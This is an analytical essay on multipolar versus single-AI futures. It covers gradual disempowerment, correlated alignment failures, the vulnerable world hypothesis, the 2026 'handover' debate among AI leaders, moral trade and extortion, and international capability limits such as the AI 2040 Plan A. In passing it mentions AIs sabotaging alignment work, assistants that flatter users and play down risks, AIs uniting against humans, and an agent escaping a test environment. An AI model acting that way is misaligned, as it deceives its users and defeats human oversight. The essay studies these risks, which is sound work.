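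A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* tried to identify what the two sides disagree about. Some people may think humans would lose power even if everyone had a loyal AI in charge of their assets, while others may think most people would never get such an AI. The second worry is easier to defend because the company that sells an assistant decides what it will and won't do. The assistant might detect that its user was losing power and still refuse to help with a remedy the company had forbidden.

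When Davidson tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he also relies on slightly misaligned AIs. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models. Most customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on the truth use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of them would be working on alignment, and they would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

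He also thinks people can leave much of the problem until later, because a gradual change would give them time to understand it and they would have AIs to help them respond. Waiting is reasonable only if people can tell when they are about to lose the ability to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AIs make, and how much popular culture people still produce. Decisions made by AIs may be the hardest of these to count, because a board that approves everything its AI recommends will still appear to be in charge.

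## Whether a world of many AIs is better than a world of one

People could lose their influence to one AI or to many, but the risk may differ. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with many. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly, just as about half of many coin tosses come up heads. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather people were nearly sure of having some powerful allies than depended on a single AI.

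On average, friendly AIs hold a tenth of the power whether there is one AI or many. Having more AIs makes it more likely that people have at least one ally, but less likely that their allies are in the majority.

| Independent AIs | Chance that at least one is friendly | Chance that most are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |
| 101 | 99.998% | practically zero |

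The argument therefore works if a few allies can protect people, and fails if people need most of the AIs on their side.

### Whether a tenth is enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose two hostile AIs each hold 45 per cent of the world's power and a friendly one holds 10 per cent. Any two of them can beat the third, so both hostile AIs have a reason to seek the friendly one's support, and it can ask them to keep people safe in return. If the hostile AIs hold 60 and 30 per cent instead, the stronger one can win alone, so the friendly AI has nothing to offer. Ten friendly AIs would also have little leverage among ninety hostile ones of the same size, because the ninety could form a majority without them despite any other disagreements.

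The other danger is a war between AIs, which could kill people even if no AI wanted them dead. Suppose friendly AIs protect people perfectly in peacetime, but each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone. After 229 years, the chance that people have survived is 10 per cent, no better than in the gamble on a single AI, and it keeps falling. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the one-time gamble could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough, but on balance they would still choose many AIs.

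### Failures that come together

The 10 per cent argument also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. But AI companies use similar methods, train on much the same human writing and hire one another's researchers. If their shared methods have a hidden flaw, all their AIs will probably have it. In the extreme case, all the AIs succeed or fail together, and having a million of them is as risky as having one.

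Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of numbers. If the correlation between any two of n AIs is ρ, the friendly share varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent AIs. A thousand AIs with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. What helps people is the number of different approaches to alignment. If three companies with unrelated methods each made a billion copies of one model, people would have three chances of an ally, or 27 per cent.

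Having many AIs could also help developers learn because, as Millidge argues, a mistake in one need not be final. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation usually spends less on looking for faults than a whole industry does, so a deceptive AI may fool one organisation more easily. Members of the public have often found problems in new models that the companies' own testers missed.

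How much developers can learn from failed AIs depends on how many failures people can survive. If developers learned enough from each failure to remove a tenth of the remaining risk, they would need 21 failures to bring the chance that a new AI is unfriendly from 90 per cent to just under 10. The failed AIs would also still exist unless someone could shut them down. And once every company adopted the method that seemed to work best, all their AIs would share its remaining faults.

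### The political case for many

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still be dangerous if it is the only one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview with the podcast Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), that he would rather see "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. According to Parekh's *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* (2026), Altman reasons that society is robust because many people work together and keep each other in check. Altman used to worry that AI would lead to one central mind, but he now sees more promise in teams of agents that check and compete with one another.

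A trillion AIs would not necessarily provide many checks, because one company might control them all. They might also work together well enough to be far more capable than any one of them. They would stay only slightly superhuman if somebody stopped developers from building anything smarter.

Altman has also discussed the opposite approach, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told OpenAI's staff that this was one of three proposals the industry had considered for developing AI safely.

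The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a broader case for many AIs in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026). He describes a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on the most trustworthy people building a perfect AI before anyone else does, and a "Plural" world, where it depends on nearly everyone having powerful AI. He expects accidents and crimes in the Plural world, as there were with the printing press and the internet. But he argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. He concludes that anyone who wants a singleton should have to produce extremely strong evidence.

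History supports his fear of tyranny. The worst dictatorships of the last century had foreign rivals that could defeat them, outlast them or take in their refugees, and a singleton would have none. But the free societies he admires also depended on their citizens' labour, which machines could replace. Past technologies are also a poor guide to one that could end civilisation, because if an earlier one had done so, nobody would be here to learn from it. The burden of proof is therefore more evenly shared than he suggests.

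*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further dangers of central control. Competition for the top job would favour ruthless people, and everyone would depend on a system that attackers would have strong reasons to target. Countries with nuclear weapons might also attack if they believed a rival was about to take control of the world, even if that rival would have ruled well.

### When one of many can do great harm

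A commenter on Naam's essay compared a diversity of AIs to "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". If any one AI can cause a catastrophe, the arithmetic of the 10 per cent argument favours having one AI over many. Suppose alignment has improved and each AI has a 90 per cent chance of being friendly. A single AI would then have a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, but there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent AIs was hostile.

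Bostrom set out the general problem in a 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, for useful technologies, some are grey, for technologies with mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball largely by luck. If, for example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and one person in a million wanted to, there would now be about 8,000 such people. Similarly, if only one in a billion of Altman's trillion AIs went wrong, there would be 1,000 dangerous ones.

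According to the hypothesis, continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no effective global government exists, and people have many different motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true.

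The remedy would depend on the technology. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, preventing their use would require extremely thorough policing, perhaps including mass surveillance, but each country could police itself, provided all of them did it well. States would need enforceable agreements to deal with a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, or with activities that each do a little damage and together ruin the world, as in Critch's story of companies that use up the oxygen. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a final authority over a few dangerous activities, which is much less than a single AI in charge of everything. Even that limited authority has risks, as Hanson has warned that stronger global governance could create a single point of failure and reduce competition between political systems.

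Naam expects that giving nearly everyone powerful AI will itself make the world more secure. He may be right about software. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes how advanced AIs found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure in October 2026, and their disclosure became part of an urgent effort to strengthen software worldwide. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can usually help fix it, but doctors can't quickly repair the weaknesses in the human body that an AI-designed virus exploits. Widespread access is much safer where defenders can fix a weakness about as fast as attackers can find it.

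### The dispute over handing control to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep making the important decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and had described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society.

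Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Amodei also accused rival executives of talking about human control without changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

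Some of the confusion comes from two similar views, which Scott Alexander distinguishes, as Parekh reports in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026). Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the second view plausible. The writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates, from her impression of conversations, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that people in the industry expect AI to take over because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

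Supporters of a handover often cite self-driving cars, arguing that once AI drives more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive far less. This is a good argument about cars, because anyone can count crashes and a city can bring human drivers back. It is weaker for government, because people disagree about how to judge one and might not be able to take back the army and the police after handing them to AIs. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to maintain in practice, because people may sensibly delegate a thousand separate tasks that together may amount to governing. This could happen with one AI or a trillion, so Altman's preference for many would not by itself keep people in charge.

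### Who should choose the future's values

An essay in Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* describes Hanson as accusing people who fear AI of treating AIs as alien and seeking too much control over what the future will value. By default, our human descendants' values would also come to differ greatly from ours, so anyone who would let human descendants go their own way has to explain why AI descendants should be treated differently.

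Yudkowsky has argued that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worthless. For example, an AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith finds parts of this argument unconvincing but thinks it exposes a real problem, because humans' values could diverge from one another in the same way. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible agree about most things today. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. By Yudkowsky's standard, many people would be dangerous rulers for everyone else.

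Carlsmith concludes that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. People with different values can live together because none of them can impose their values on all the rest. But the absence of a dictator isn't enough, because a world full of AIs that make staples and thumbtacks may be little better than a world with one AI that makes only paperclips, and people could be dead in both. Those who hold good values need enough power to protect those values, but they don't need to rule everyone else.

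One commenter replied that powerful strangers aren't always a threat. The commenter doubted that life would be better in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though their own share of power would be larger. This is a fair point about newcomers who trade with the people already there, but it is much weaker for AIs that need nothing from people. The commenter also accepts that warlike AIs, or AIs that united against humans, could be very bad.

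Hanson's objection is strongest against a ruler that would permanently fix one generation's values. It gives people no reason to accept successors who would kill them, since parents can let their children disagree with them and still object to being killed.

### Trading between different values

The number of rulers would matter less if everyone who thought long enough came to the same correct view of what is good, and acted on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) says that a surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a global dictator might do so. The essay gives reasons for doubt. People agree on the value of health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any goal, and that agreement may end once everyone has plenty, just as two people who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.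 Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people won't act on them, and if there are none, there is little reason to expect everyone's reflection to end in the same place.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, because most people want only so much for themselves. So far the evidence is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away about $50 billion.

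Forethought puts more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that both sides think improve the world. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, most people might want a pleasant, familiar civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the minority takes all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy more than one value. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could agree to create beings that have both.

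Trade works less well when both sides want every galaxy for incompatible uses. Similar values can make trade harder. For example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Trade also requires that someone with good values has something to trade, which is a reason to spread power widely. Suppose one person in 1,000 would reach the correct moral view and act on it. A random group of ten rulers would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include one. Real rulers are not a random sample, so the odds could be better or worse. Voting does not guarantee a good result either, because a majority could ban what a minority values most.

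#### The problem of threats

When many parties hold power, they can also threaten one another. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources left for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

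Carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh all the good in the world. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources to do good and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If the same resources can produce 100 times as much harm as good, the world ends up with 99 units of good and 100 of harm. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion.

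A single ruler that nobody could threaten would avoid the problem of extortion, but only that ruler's values would count. Together, the arguments about trade and threats favour having many holders of power, all bound by an effective ban on extortion. Forethought isn't sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable, or that everyone would agree to it.

### Limits without a single ruler

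Several proposals would leave power with many people and companies but make them follow common rules. These proposals make very different assumptions about enforcement.

Naam's Plural world requires the fewest assumptions. It relies on defenders being able to contain attackers with equally good AI, and on wide access to keep any one group from gaining too much power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests technical methods that could do some of a central authority's work. Programs that can reach only the data they need would limit the damage from a break-in. Personal AIs that could read one another's code could make agreements and check in advance that everyone would keep them. But these methods restrain only the people who use them, so someone could still build a dangerous AI without them.

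On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that competition helps prevent concentration of power, so all developers should accept the same limits. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

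One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, which restates the loss figures that OpenAI published earlier in November. But models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 did, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its AI far more powerful.

AI companies have shown some willingness to hold back. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported in September that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Because pausing puts a company at a disadvantage, it might pause for a few weeks by itself but would want its rivals to be bound by the same rules before it paused for years.

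### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that people will probably lose control of superintelligent AI if the present race continues. They think that even if companies align it, a tiny group or a single person could control the world's only superintelligences for some months, long enough to take over. They recommend what they call Plan A, and tell a story in which governments adopt it just in time.

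In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies in different countries catch up with the leaders, and then all improve their AIs slowly together. The governments also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The name, modelled on nuclear deterrence, implies that each side could destroy the computing power the other needs for AI.

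If every company published its research, this would help dozens of them reach the frontier of a dangerous technology, but no company would have a secret lead to exploit. The lag that lets a leader attack first in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model would become much shorter. Governments could see what is happening in other countries, and outside researchers could look for flaws. However, dangerous knowledge would spread too, and the companies would probably adopt the same published methods, so their AIs would be more likely to fail together.

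Plan A assumes that inspectors can find secret projects. Suppose the deal limits public projects to a tenth of their full speed, and a hidden project can reach a fifth of it. The hidden project would advance twice as fast, and could start from everything the public projects had published. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, it would have a 33 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years and a 9 per cent chance for eleven, from 2029 to 2040. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. But better algorithms would let a hidden project do more with fewer chips, and Plan A requires everyone to publish their algorithms.

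The plan also assumes that governments would punish a violation once they found it. By the late 2030s, hospitals, banks and factories might depend on the data centres that a government was threatening to destroy. Destroying them could harm millions of people and start a war, so a country might expect to get away with small violations. A false alarm could also lead a government to attack a country that had kept the agreement.

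Plan A would create a single final authority over AI development and leave most other power divided, as long as neither the United States nor China could break the deal and get away with it. Otherwise, the race might start again with dozens of companies at the frontier.
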